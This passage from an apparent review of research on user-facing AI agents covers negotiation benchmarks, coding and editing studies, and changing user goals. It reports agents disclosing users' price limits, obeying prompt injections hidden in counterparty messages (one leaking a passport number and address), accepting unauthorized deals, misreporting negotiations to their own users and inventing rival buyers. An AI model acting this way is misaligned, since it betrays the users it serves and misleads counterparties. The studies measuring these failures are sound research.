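In the restaurant sale, the user might let the assistant accept any price up to $80, tell it to ask about prices between $80 and $100, and forbid anything higher. An assistant that accepts $90 without asking earns the user a surplus of $10 but breaches its duty of obedience.

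The benchmark combines 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, with seven counterparty tactics each, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. A program plays the counterparty, as in TERMS-Bench, but here the agent's words can also change the terms. If the agent reveals the user's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there. A simulated user answers requests for approval. Liu counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* if it has the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

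A hand-written program that follows the rules carefully achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios, with an average surplus of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the user's limit and 1 is the best faithful result. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced its surplus to zero. For two language models, adding such a sentence reduced the surplus by about 0.3 in negotiations that otherwise ended in a deal without revealing the limit.

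Liu ran 17 open-weight models on the 1,435 scenarios of the test set. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one of the three duties, and the share for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. Ranking the models by deal rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by faithful success (rank correlation 0.90), so deal rate is a reasonable way to compare models, though a poor way to judge whether a particular deal was acceptable.

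Models were more likely to reveal the user's limit than to accept a deal worse than it. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2–80% of negotiations and accepted a worse deal in 1–26%. In one billing dispute, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but said the customer would complain unless they agreed on at least $145, which was the customer's limit. The company then agreed to a $145 credit.

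The most damaging tactic on average was a *prompt injection*, an instruction to the agent hidden in the counterparty's message. Models followed the injected instruction in 5–57% of the negotiations that contained one. In one case, an agent gave the user's passport number and home address for a fake compliance check.

The 48% figure probably overstates the problem for the best current delegates. Liu tested models with up to about 120 billion parameters, mostly with reasoning turned off, and no proprietary frontier models. The counterparty also exploits a revealed limit perfectly, which today's language models often fail to do. Nobody has checked by hand how often the automatic disclosure detectors are wrong. Even so, prompting did little to fix the problem in the one model Liu tried it on. A list of duties had no significant effect, and a more elaborate prompt reduced breaches mainly by cutting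 the deal rate from 59% to 26%. A software check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it didn't read messages, so it couldn't prevent disclosures.

### Bargaining with the user present

In Liu's benchmark, the user answers only when asked. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents that had a user to talk to with agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences. The study ran eight models through seven games, including Deal or No Deal, two games from NegotiationArena and a car sale. When a user was present, the agent consulted the user privately before bargaining, could ask questions during it, and needed the user's consent for the final deal. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, who couldn't see the messages between the two agents.

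Across 11,200 runs, agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They made five offers instead of about three and conceded in smaller steps. They also presented the user's flexible preferences as fixed demands in 17% of runs, compared with 3%. One agent told the other side that a target was non-negotiable after its user had said it wasn't a hard minimum.

Part of the gain could come from adding a second model that gives good advice. Weaker agents would then benefit most, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did gain the most, at 19.0%. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% with a copy of itself as the user, so having a more capable user can't be the whole explanation. A user who always gave a passive reply such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain. A user who took part only in the opening consultation produced a gain of 7.0%, about half the full effect.

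The agents also behaved worse. They misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs, usually by misreporting the negotiation, compared with 8.6% with the passive user. In one run, an agent pushed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. Misconduct toward the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing a rival buyer, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Neither kind of misconduct was measurably related to the payout.

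The increase in misconduct toward the other side is better evidence that a user's presence changes behavior, because an agent without a user has nobody on its own side to mislead. Longer negotiations explain about a third of that increase. Rates of misconduct toward users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the LLM judge that identified the misconduct, may have been more lenient toward models from its own family. The users were also simulated, though the result for the passive user suggests that the effect doesn't require realistic conversation.

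An experiment with real people could be read as showing the opposite, that users hinder the model. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, each with private values for the colors. The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which 216 people played it for money. In the 2026 version, participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. An *advisor* suggested trades, a *coach* commented on the participant's own proposals, and a *delegate* acted alone. Participants chose at each move whether to use the help.

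Participants most often preferred the advisor (44%), and only 19% preferred the delegate, but groups earned significantly more surplus only with access to the delegate. The model's proposals were better than people's in every condition, but people using the advisor or the coach changed or ignored those proposals. The delegate's trades also raised surplus by 21.6% for people who weren't using it.

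The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues measured the surplus of the whole group in a game where good trades benefit both sides. Most of the gain that Pan and colleagues found came from a sale and the division of $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where a trade can benefit both sides, having a user made no significant difference on average. An involved user may therefore help an agent claim more of the surplus without helping it find better trades.

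### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to the one its recipient already owned.

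Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Across all four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

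The participants didn't notice the price gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. These were colleagues trading inexpensive things in a friendly market, so the size of the gap may differ in other markets. But if people overlook a difference of about a fifth of the median price, satisfaction surveys are a poor way to tell whether a delegate bargains well.

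Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, the discount factors in the prompt explained 90% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. These factors defined the agents' payoffs and both sides knew them, whereas a request to "negotiate hard" mostly affects style. Instructions may matter more when they change the agent's goals.

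A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the user's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

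### Profit, fairness and fidelity

Most of these benchmarks reward profit. But in a sale where only the price is negotiated, two delegates can't both get 70% of the surplus, so if every user switched to a stronger model, the gains would cancel out. Better delegates can benefit everyone only by closing deals that would otherwise fail, wasting less time, or finding trades that suit both sides, as they did in the chip game.

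Giving the highest score to an even split ($80 in the restaurant sale) for the sake of fairness would penalize a delegate for saving its user money. The right split is also debatable when one side is a large company and the other is a patient with a medical bill. Asking the participants doesn't resolve this, since people in *Project Deal* rated systematically unequal deals as equally fair.

Fidelity to the user's instructions is the criterion closest to collaboration, and it can conflict with the other two. One participant in *Project Deal* wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another asked his agent to open with very low offers. A low profit could be a success for the first but a failure for the second. The user's goals can also change during bargaining. In 30% of Liu's situations, the user tightens the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that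 models reached after such a change satisfied only the old limit.

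## Refining a piece of work through feedback

Iterative refinement begins once there is a draft to criticize. When the user wants the dinner invitation shorter and then warmer, the goal stays the same and the draft falls short of it. Moving the dinner to Saturday would change the goal, because the old invitation was right when the assistant wrote it.

Comments often both correct a fault and add a detail that the original request left out, as in "Shorter, and say that the food is vegan." The coding benchmarks below rely on this mixture, since their simulated developers mention many requirements only after seeing code that lacks them.

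Refinement also differs from *self-revision*, in which a model rewrites its answer before anyone comments. Self-revision adds no information and seems to achieve little. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test that grades answers against checklists, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the time at the first attempt and 31.3% after four rounds of revision without feedback. Llama 3.1 70B stayed just under 5% without feedback but reached 45% after a single round when it was given the checklist. When models were given only half of the checklist, they fixed those items and made little progress on the others.

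### What a comment asks of the model

When a user gives feedback such as "the opening is too stiff", the assistant has to work out which sentence the user means, fix it, and leave everything else, including the date and address, unchanged.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models up to five attempts at tasks from several existing benchmarks, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 842 of the revisions with the feedback and judged that 44% addressed every point, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. Under the stricter annotator guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a revision fails if it meets only one of two requests, so 56% of these revisions would fail. The labels are rough because they come from one model, whose instructions the researchers developed from 14 examples.

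Some revisions changed nothing, and others changed the wrong thing. In coding, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program 48% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In another task, the assistant was supposed to give advice on side jobs and decline every other topic, but GPT-5.2 answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback pointed this out, but in each of its four revisions GPT-5.2 kept the answer and only recommended a different side job. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also cites earlier work which found that models can keep a wrong answer even when the critic knows the right one.

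Yen and colleagues found that many revisions addressed all of the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had been right before. This was most common in tasks with many simultaneous criteria and less common in coding.

The content of the feedback also made a large difference. In one set of tasks that require specialist knowledge, models that started over on each attempt eventually met 36.5% of the criteria their first answer had failed. The figure was 34.4% when they were told only that the answer was wrong, 36.8% when they received a critique from a model that couldn't see the grading criteria, and 73.8% when the critiquing model could see them. Real users are probably somewhere between these two critics, since they know what they want but may not be able to say exactly what is missing.

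A model's ability to use feedback seems to be separate from its ability to succeed by retrying. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from four more attempts with feedback had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the gain from four more attempts without it. Final success rates with and without feedback did correlate (0.68), mostly because both include the same kind of first attempt.

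### A developer who adds requirements

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested refinement in longer coding work. They chose 75 tasks with several layers of requirements, 25 from each of three demanding single-turn benchmarks. In the single-turn version, the agent receives the whole specification. In the interactive version, a simulated developer opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan.

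The developer becomes more demanding once the agent has written code. After each round of work, it searches the agent's files and raises one problem at a time, for example that a function should also return an error. It can read the code but can't edit or run it. The conversation is supposed to continue until the developer has told the agent every requirement, and runs average about seven user messages. The original benchmark's verifier then checks the final code, as it does in the single-turn version.

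| Model | Complete request (%) | Conversation (%) | 95% interval for conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 20.2–34.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 18.5–32.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 12.1–24.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 9.9–21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 13.2–25.7 |

The two best models kept only just over half of their single-turn resolve rate, even though they did far more work. GPT 5.5 took an average of 425 tool steps per task, compared with 109 when given the complete request, and the cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

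Each model attempted the single-turn tasks once and the interactive tasks twice, with a different language model playing the developer each time. Even with so few tasks, the losses of about 24 points for Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are too large to be chance, but Sonnet 4.6's loss of under three points could easily be. The two leaders are too close to rank. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction and so missed the later requirements.

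#### Where the runs failed

Raghavendra and colleagues audited 287 failed runs, using GPT 5.5 to label the causes of failure. A run could receive several labels, so the shares below are of labels, not runs.

| Failure type | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | About a third | A new traffic counter in a networking library always read zero |
| Forgotten requirement | About a third | A new way to promote a queue's consumers left out the notifications the developer had asked for earlier |
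| Misunderstanding or bad assumption | About 14% | The agent stored a group of errors as if it were one error |
| Requirement never stated | About 12% | The verifier expected a default list of allowed websites, which the developer hadn't mentioned |
| Regression | The rest | Later changes broke a fallback rule that the agent had already added at the developer's request |

Bugs also cause single-turn attempts to fail, so the share of failures they cause is little evidence of harm from the conversation. Forgotten requirements and regressions are better evidence, because they occur when a model fails to keep what was already right or agreed while working on something else.

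The developer never stated the requirement behind 12% of the labels. This is a flaw in the benchmark that makes the agents look worse than they are, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Opus 4.8 failed 110 of its 150 interactive runs. If 12% of those had failed only because of a missing requirement, correcting them would add 13 successes and raise its resolve rate from 27% to about 35%, still well below 51%. The share of runs that failed for this reason could be somewhat higher than the share of labels. A less demanding simulated developer raised the two leaders' rates by only a few points.

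Another analysis suggests that the agents usually found out what the developer wanted. GPT 5.5 split each specification into smaller goals, and Sonnet 4.6 checked which of them appeared in the agent's plan and in each version of the code. The best plans covered more than 80% of the goals before the developer gave any feedback. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% on average, yet the verifier accepted at most about a quarter of their work. The verifier accepts work only if everything is correct, and an agent can address a goal without implementing it correctly.

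The study also measures rework. *Churn overhead* compares all the lines an agent added or deleted along the way with the size of the final change:

churn overhead = (lines changed over all revisions − lines in the final change) / lines in the final change

Suppose an agent changes 400 lines in its first version, then 100 and 60 in two revisions, and the final change comes to 450 lines. The overhead is (560 − 450) / 450, or about 24%. Lower overhead means that a developer who reviews each version has less to reread, which a resolve rate doesn't capture. Opus 4.8 had the lowest overhead of the five models.

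### Success by number of turns

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) runs the tests after every turn instead of only at the end. The benchmark has 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 code repositories. Fifty tasks contain one issue and allow five turns, and 22 contain two linked issues and allow eight. The simulated user first describes what went wrong, often vaguely, then chooses each later message based on the agent's reply and the latest test results. A session ends when all the tests pass or the turns run out.

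Besides the resolve rate, they report a *length-discounted pass rate* (LDPR), which gives more credit for finishing early:

LDPR = (K + 1 − k) / K if all the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

K is the maximum number of turns, and k is the number the agent used. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code, for example because it asks a question, counts as half a turn.

In a task with one issue, K = 5. An agent that makes two wrong edits and succeeds on its third has k = 3 and scores (5 + 1 − 3) / 5 = 0.6. Another agent asks a question, gets a useful answer, and fixes the bug on its first edit. The question adds 0.5 to k and the edit adds 1, so k = 1.5 and the agent scores (5 + 1 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.9. Asking the question lowered its score by 0.1 but avoided two wrong edits.

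Under this steep discount, an agent that fixes a one-issue bug on the fifth turn scores only 0.2, whereas the return Zeng and colleagues used in training would subtract at most 0.01 for effort. Whether 0.2 is fair depends on the user. It may seem fair to someone who has to test each attempt by hand, but too low to someone who sent five short messages to fix a bug that would otherwise have taken a day.

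The table shows six of the 11 agents, with the percentage of tasks resolved within one, two, four and eight turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | LDPR | 95% interval for LDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 0.640 | 0.553–0.722 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 0.593 | 0.499–0.684 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 0.569 | 0.486–0.649 |
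| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 0.561 | 0.481–0.639 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7 | 36.1 | 61.1 | 70.8 | 0.500 | 0.412–0.587 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.391 | 0.301–0.485 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn and GPT-6-Astra leads by the eighth, with Claude Opus 5 ahead at most of the turn budgets in between. Wu, Luo and colleagues conclude that single-turn performance isn't enough to describe how well an agent works interactively.

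The change in leader is uncertain. GPT-6-Astra finished only one task out of 72 ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6. The top four agents' LDPR intervals overlap heavily, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, because every agent attempted the same tasks. The paired tests take this into account. They distinguished only five of the 55 pairs of agents by resolve rate after one turn, five by final resolve rate and 17 by LDPR. Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, which count as failures.

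The early gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, 23 tasks to nine, is more likely to be real, but by the fourth turn GPT-6-Astra was three tasks ahead. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that agents improve at different speeds, but they give a user who is willing to send eight messages little reason to prefer any one of the top four over the others.

### Why conversation lowers one score and raises the other

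*SWE-INTERACT* finds that conversation cuts the best agents' success by about half, while *UserSWE* finds that success rises several times over as the conversation goes on. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two baselines give the agent different amounts of information. The *SWE-INTERACT* baseline supplies the complete specification, so the comparison measures the loss when the same requirements arrive in pieces. The *UserSWE* baseline is the result after an incomplete opening message, so later turns supply the missing information.

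Both can be true of the same agent. A hypothetical agent might solve 15 of 100 tasks from the opening message alone, 60 after eight turns of feedback, and 75 when it receives the complete request at the start. A study that compared feedback with the opening message alone would report a gain of 45 tasks, while one that compared it with the complete request would report a loss of 15.

The *UserSWE* results offer some support for this explanation. On a separate set of 42 single-turn tasks with full issue reports, the four leading agents solved between 59.5% and 78.6%. On the benchmark's own tasks, they solved between 12.5% and 31.9% in the first turn. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The low first-turn scores are also partly due to the benchmark's design. In 22 of the 72 tasks, the user raises the second issue as a problem that appeared after the first fix, so an agent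 could pass in the first turn only by fixing a bug the user had not yet mentioned.

Other differences also favor rising scores in *UserSWE*:

- *Measure.* The share of tasks resolved within k turns can't fall as k grows, because a session stops as soon as the tests pass. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the agent can break working code in a later turn and fail.
- *Feedback.* The *UserSWE* simulator chooses what to say partly from the test results, so its messages tend to concern whatever is still failing. The simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* knows the requirements but not the verifier's results.
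- *Strictness.* If a correct fix fails a *UserSWE* test only because it uses, say, a different function name, the judging models can rewrite the test. The new version counts only if it passes on the agent's code and still fails on the original code.
- *Models.* The agents in *UserSWE* are newer.

Yen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of feedback, since their models start with the same complete task and get the same number of attempts with or without it. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, models solved at most about 14% in five independent attempts and up to 50% in five attempts with feedback. The critics who gave this feedback could see the grading criteria, so the result shows how much good feedback can help. An ordinary user's comments would probably help less.

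The two coding studies both suggest that giving an agent a complete request works best when the user can write one, and that feedback otherwise recovers much of what the request left out.

### Replaying real sessions

Both benchmarks construct a conversation from a finished specification or a known bug. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead built *SWE-Together* from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They searched 11,260 recorded sessions for ones with a recoverable copy of the code, a clear goal and a result they could check. Only 109, or about 1%, became tasks, 48 of them from the SWE-chat collection.

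The original user's follow-up messages can't just be sent again, because a complaint about a missing test makes no sense if the agent has written the test. For each task, the researchers instead extract what the user wanted and the circumstances that led to each follow-up. After every agent turn, a user simulator checks whether any of those circumstances have arisen. If they have, it sends a message adapted to the agent's work. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

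An LLM judge scores the final code from 0 to 1 against a rubric written before any of the tested agents ran, and 0.85 counts as a pass. A second measure, *User Correction*, counts how much the user had to steer:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only implies doubt. Two corrections and one nudge add up to 2.2. New requests and ordinary questions don't count, so an agent isn't penalized when its user asks for something more.

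| Model | Runs passed (%) | Tasks passed in both runs (%) | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 52 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 48 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 46 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 42 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 35 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 29 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40 | 26 | 2.17 |

Across the seven models, the correlation between the pass rate and User Correction is −0.92, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. Some of this relationship is nearly automatic, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. User Correction still adds information, because the two GLM models needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 even though they passed less often. A user who cares about interruptions might accept the lower pass rate.

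These tasks have no complete-request version, so the pass rates don't show whether conversation helped or hurt. The realistic maximum is also below 100%, since the changes from the original sessions passed on only 78% of the 93 tasks for which the researchers could extract them. About a third of the goals those changes missed concerned how the agent worked, such as explaining a change to the user, which code alone can't satisfy. They missed other goals because the extraction left out part of the work or the original solution was flawed.

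The selection also excluded sessions without a clear goal or a checkable result, so the results don't represent them. These may be the sessions where users struggle most to explain what they want. The simulated user also can't interrupt an agent mid-turn, whereas the developers in SWE-chat often did.

### Repeated edits to a document

Unlike code, most documents have no tests that can catch a regression, and a user who asks for one change to a long report may not reread the rest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a series of edits.

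The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and editing tasks that come in reversible pairs. In one pair, the model first splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original content, so nobody has to write a correct answer for every task.

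Each field has its own program that compares the result with the original. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g does. The main experiment chains ten round trips (20 edits) and puts unrelated documents in the prompt to imitate a real workplace.

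| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

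The losses accumulate, but they slow down. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% on the first round trip and had 71.5% left after ten. If it had lost 5.7% of the remainder each time, it would have had about 56% left (0.943¹⁰). In a run of 100 edits, its score fell below 60 and was still declining at the end.

The averages also don't show that many round trips were nearly perfect before one lost ten points or more. Such failures account for at least 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its 20-edit runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones more often kept it but introduced errors. Users can probably notice a missing paragraph more easily than a changed number.

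Several conditions made the damage worse. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unrelated documents raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. All four models tested with tools for running code and writing files did slightly worse with them. The tools let a model change one line without copying out the rest, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. The researchers used a basic set-up, so a well-designed editing tool might still help.

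The type of document mattered even more. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models had more trouble with splitting, merging and classifying than with local changes to the text.

Each edit in DELEGATE-52 is a new single-turn session with the current documents and one instruction, and no user looks at the result or comments on it. It therefore tests only one part of iterative refinement, keeping what was already right. Its percentages don't carry over directly to a normal writing session, because most comments on a draft ask for something smaller than reorganizing the whole document, and a user who notices an error can have it fixed before the next edit.

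Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), by the same three researchers, makes a similar point. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says it doesn't measure whether a task was completed or users were satisfied. Commercial systems can add verification steps and specialized tools that the experiment lacked. Newer models may also do better, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 over 16 months of development. But a user who makes many edits without checking the whole document has no feedback to give, so the mistakes will stay in.

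## When the user revises a requirement or switches task

In most of the conversations described so far, the user's requirements stayed valid, so an assistant could do well by collecting and remembering them all. When the user's goal changes, some earlier requirements no longer apply, so remembering everything is not enough.

In an extended version of the restaurant search, the user settles on Brooklyn, wonders whether Queens would be better, and then decides against it. This is a *rejected proposal*, a change that the user raises and then turns down.

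| What the user does | Kind of message | Active intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a restaurant in New York | Opening request | Find a restaurant; New York |
| Adds that the guests are vegan | Disclosure | Find a restaurant; New York; vegan |
| Changes the area to Brooklyn | Revision | Find a restaurant; Brooklyn; vegan |
| Suggests Queens, then drops the idea | Rejected proposal | Find a restaurant; Brooklyn; vegan |
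| Asks for a table | Task switch | Book a table; Brooklyn; vegan |

No simple rule produces the requirements in the last row. An assistant that applies everything the user mentioned has three areas to choose from. An assistant that uses the most recently mentioned area books a table in Queens. An assistant that follows only the last message has neither the area nor the diet.

### Building a conversation backwards

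To test models on such changes, Tack and colleagues needed many conversations whose final answers a verifier could check. They started from single-turn problems with known answers and worked backwards:

1. *Extract the intent.* GPT 5.1 splits the problem into a task and a list of details, such as booking a table, Brooklyn and vegan.
2. *Put it last.* By the final turn, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the original answer is still correct.
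3. *Invent what came before.* For a revision, GPT 5.1 replaces one detail with a wrong value, which the user states first and corrects later. For a task switch, it writes an earlier task that leads to the final one and shares some of its details. A disclosure only requires holding a detail back.
4. *Schedule the messages.* A program spreads the changes over the turns. A wrong value has to come before its correction, and the user finishes describing one task before switching to the next. Each message contains only what is new.

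One of the original problems is to name an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates to A.D. 1350. In the converted version, the user might first give the date as A.D. 1400. An earlier task might be to find which landmarks near Santa Fe protect ancestral Pueblo sites.

GPT 5.1 also checks the results by solving each problem from the extracted intent. Tack and colleagues discard a problem if the answer no longer matches, and they discard an invented task if its extra details would change the final answer. They need this check because the user doesn't say which details stop applying after a switch.

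The original benchmark's verifier scores only the final answer. The scores are therefore about as reliable as the original benchmark's, but they don't measure anything that happened earlier, so an assistant that handles the first six messages badly and the seventh well gets full marks.

### Results across four domains

The main test has two disclosures, two revisions and two task switches, so a conversation has up to seven turns. Nine models were tested, and for seven of them the table compares accuracy on the complete request with accuracy after the changes.

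| Model | Math (%) | Database queries (%) | Search (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
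| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

The math result is the best supported. It comes from 200 problems, and all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points on grade-school questions that they almost always solve in a single turn. The other samples are smaller, with 100 database queries, 100 search questions and 50 coding problems, so Gemini's two-point drop in coding is a difference of one problem.

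The zeros in coding have a different cause. Agents could make 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT 5.1, used them all, almost entirely to read files. Fewer than four calls in 100 edited or ran code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to hit the limit, so the researchers raised theirs to 200, and DeepSeek then did as well as it had with the complete request. The zeros probably reflect the call limit more than the agents' ability to follow a changing goal, so averaging them with the other scores would be misleading.

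More reasoning didn't prevent the losses. In math, after the changes, GPT 5.1 scored 82% with its reasoning mode on and 83% with it off.

### Which changes cost most

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately, with two changes per conversation. These are GPT 5.5's results:

| Changes | Math (%) | Database queries (%) | Search (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete request) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
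| Two disclosures | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions did little harm. GPT 5.5 lost two points in math and three on databases, while GPT 5.1 lost 1.5 points in math and none on databases. Task switches did much more harm in these two domains. GPT 5.5 lost 11.5 points in math and 15 on databases, and GPT 5.1 lost 11 and 13.

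A switch is difficult partly because the user's message leaves out much of what the model needs for the new task. In one database conversation, the user asks for a list of customers and then for a count instead. The count should cover only women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov, but the user gave those conditions earlier and doesn't repeat them, so the model has to carry them over to the new task. Accuracy in math was even lower when more disclosures or revisions followed the switch and the model had to combine details from before and after it.

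In search, by contrast, disclosures did the most harm, and switches lowered GPT 5.5's score by only three points. The model also did better with all six changes than with the two disclosures alone, which is hard to explain if every change makes the task harder. The agent can make up to 50 searches per turn, so a seven-turn conversation gives it more chances to find the answer than a three-turn one. With 100 questions, some of the difference could also be chance.

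### Accepted and rejected changes

The results from Intent-Eval given earlier covered only disclosure. Chen and colleagues also designed the benchmark to compare different kinds of discussion about the same requirement. In one task, the user asks how much a chef spent on onions and then says that the chef bought 4 bags. From there, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

- *Original*: the user goes straight on to the remaining details, which are that each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50. The answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300.
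- *Neutral*: the user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation. The answer is still $300.
- *Retained*: the user suggests 2 bags, asks whether that makes sense, and then tells the assistant to ignore the revision. The answer is still $300.
- *Revised*: the user makes the same suggestion and then confirms it. The answer is now 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150.

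The last three versions each add two user messages, so comparing a decision with neutral discussion removes the effect of having two more turns. Chen and colleagues also put the proposal and the decision into a single message with the complete task, and wrote a version that states the revised task directly. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was as follows:

| Version | Everything in one message (%) | Conversation (%) |
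|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Neutral discussion | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Revised task stated directly | 90.9 | not tested |

Splitting the task lowers scores by 36.3 points, and adding neutral discussion lowers them by another 4.4. Compared with neutral discussion, an accepted change lowers scores by 1.1 points and a rejected one by 3.6. The revised tasks are barely harder, since models scored 90.9% when given the new version directly.

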